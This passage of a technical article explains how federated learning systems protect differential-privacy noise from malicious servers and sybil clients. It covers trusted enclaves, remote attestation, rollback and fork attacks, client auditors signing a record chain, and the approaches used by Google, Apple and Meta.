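Checking only the sum is much less work. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) describes a scheme in which two servers that do not collude verify each other's results. For an update with 20,000 entries, a client computes for 18 milliseconds and verification takes 9.5 milliseconds. A correct sum can still expose a client, so this check can complement the noise but not replace it.

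### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, called an enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. If an enclave adds up the updates and draws the noise, a single server can run the whole system. The enclave adds the full noise even if all the clients but one are sybils.

Clients need evidence that they are dealing with a real enclave running the approved program. In remote attestation, the processor provides this evidence by issuing a signed report with a fingerprint of the running code. The client checks the manufacturer's signature, compares the fingerprint with the approved program's, and encrypts its update so that only the enclave can read it.

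The program can enforce any rule its designers include. In Takagi and Hasegawa's system, the enclave enforces the noise and limits how often each client takes part. Its report also contains a fingerprint of the model, so the server should not be able to send different models to clients in the same round. The server can still send every client the same altered model, but the privacy proof covers that case.

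The repeated-round attack remains a threat because an enclave that must survive crashes has to leave an encrypted copy of its state with the server. The server can load an old copy (a rollback) or start two enclaves from the same copy (a fork).

A counter on a separate security chip could number the saved states so that the enclave rejects old ones. But an attacker can redirect the enclave to a similar chip on another machine (a cuckoo attack). Other systems keep the state on several enclaves. Some of these systems are safe only if the attacker controls a minority of the enclaves, and others cannot recover if most of their enclaves crash together.

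Side channels may also reveal an enclave's secrets to an attacker, through its memory access patterns or processor flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown. Attacks such as Plundervolt change the processor's voltage to cause errors, which could make an enclave skip its checks. SGAxe could expose the key that signs attestation reports, and an attacker with that key could imitate a genuine enclave. Takagi and Hasegawa recommend frequent security updates and cloud servers that block access to the voltage controls.

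They also considered combining the enclave with ordinary secure aggregation, so that readable updates never enter the enclave. A memory leak would then expose no updates. But the clients would again have to supply the noise, and sybils could leave theirs out.

### Clients as auditors

To stop rollbacks and forks without a second chip, Takagi and Hasegawa use randomly chosen clients to audit the server. Every enclave adds a signed record to a chain, and each record contains a fingerprint of the one before it.

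1. The server starts an enclave, which loads the chain and works out the current state.
2. The enclave sends its attestation report to the auditors that the previous enclave chose at random.
3. Each auditor checks the report and signs it, unless it has already signed for the same point in the chain.
4. With enough signatures, the enclave records the new round and its clients, and picks the next auditors at random.
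5. The round's clients check the new record and send their encrypted updates. The enclave adds them up, adds the noise and releases the result.

To run two versions of a round, the server needs s auditor signatures for each version. Only corrupt auditors would sign both, so if there are A auditors, at least 2s − A of them must be corrupt. The same arithmetic applies when a lying server unmasks a client in secure aggregation, but here the server cannot choose the auditors.

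For a system in which 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out, Takagi and Hasegawa give 129 as the number of auditors per round. If the enclave requires 86 signatures, the server needs at least 43 corrupt auditors, but only about 13 are corrupt on average. The chance of getting 43 or more is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ in one round and 5 × 10⁻⁹ over 10,000 rounds. This is within the design's limit of 10⁻⁸ for the whole run, and the privacy proof adds that limit to δ. Training can continue as long as no more than 43 auditors drop out.

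The overhead for clients is small. An auditor downloads about 5 KB and sends back 64 bytes, whatever the size of the model. With ten million clients and 10,000 rounds, only about one client in eight ever audits. The code that clients must trust is also short, about 700 lines excluding its libraries and the aggregation itself. Phones may struggle to verify attestation reports, so Takagi and Hasegawa suggest leaving this to an outside service such as Intel's, which clients would also have to trust.

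The calculation depends on how many clients are online. If only half the clients are online, including all the corrupt ones, the corrupt share of possible auditors rises from 10% to 20%. With the same 129 auditors and 86 signatures, a forgery would be possible in about one round in 4,000, and probably at least once in 10,000 rounds. The system would need more auditors to restore the limit.

The design also relies on a trusted registry to keep the share of corrupt clients below the assumed maximum, because a sybil with a valid identity looks like any other client. With ten million clients and a maximum of 10%, the proven limit on forgeries holds until an attacker registers more than a million fake clients. That is far harder than filling one round with 99 sybils, but a company that controls the registry could create the identities itself.

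### What do Google and Apple use?

Capano and colleagues say Google's Gboard system adds up masked, noisy information from phones. But according to Ball and colleagues, a trusted server supplies the noise, so the privacy guarantee does not protect against a malicious operator. Apple combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph, and uses the results to create personalised "Memories" from their pictures.

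Companies are also turning to trusted hardware. Takagi and Hasegawa cite Google's work on confidential federated computations and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, both from 2024, although Apple's system processes AI requests in the cloud rather than training a shared model. Papaya, Meta's federated learning system, aggregates updates in an enclave and lists the fingerprints of approved programs in a log that a trusted party manages and clients can check. Such systems can also protect against the company's own staff, but only while the enclaves remain secure and the approved program adds the noise correctly.

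### Which attacks remain possible?

In the table, "larger noise shares" means that clients add enough extra noise to allow for a planned number of colluders.

| Attack | Larger noise shares | Local noise | Noise from several servers | Enclave with client audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybils or colluders withhold or reveal their noise | **Open** above the planned number | Closed | Closed | Closed |
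| An altered model isolates one update | Limited by the noise | Limited by the noise | Limited by the noise | Limited by the noise |
| The server selects one client again and again | **Open** unless the client counts its rounds | **Open** unless the client counts its rounds | **Open** unless the client counts its rounds | Closed |
| The server repeats a round to uncover old noise | No effect if noise is independent | No effect if noise is independent | **Open** if noise is correlated and the server picks the clients | Chance of about 10⁻⁸ per run |
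| Noise has gaps or is predictable | **Open** until tested | **Open** until tested | **Open** until tested | **Open** until tested |
| Clients send poisoned updates | **Open** | **Open** | Filters help, but **open** to adaptive attacks | **Open** |
| Fake clients have valid identities | **Open**: each can remove a noise share | Cannot weaken the noise | Cannot weaken the noise | **Open** above the assumed share |
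| The trusted component fails | **Open** if masks fail | No such component | **Open** if too many servers collude | **Open** if the enclave or its signing key is compromised |
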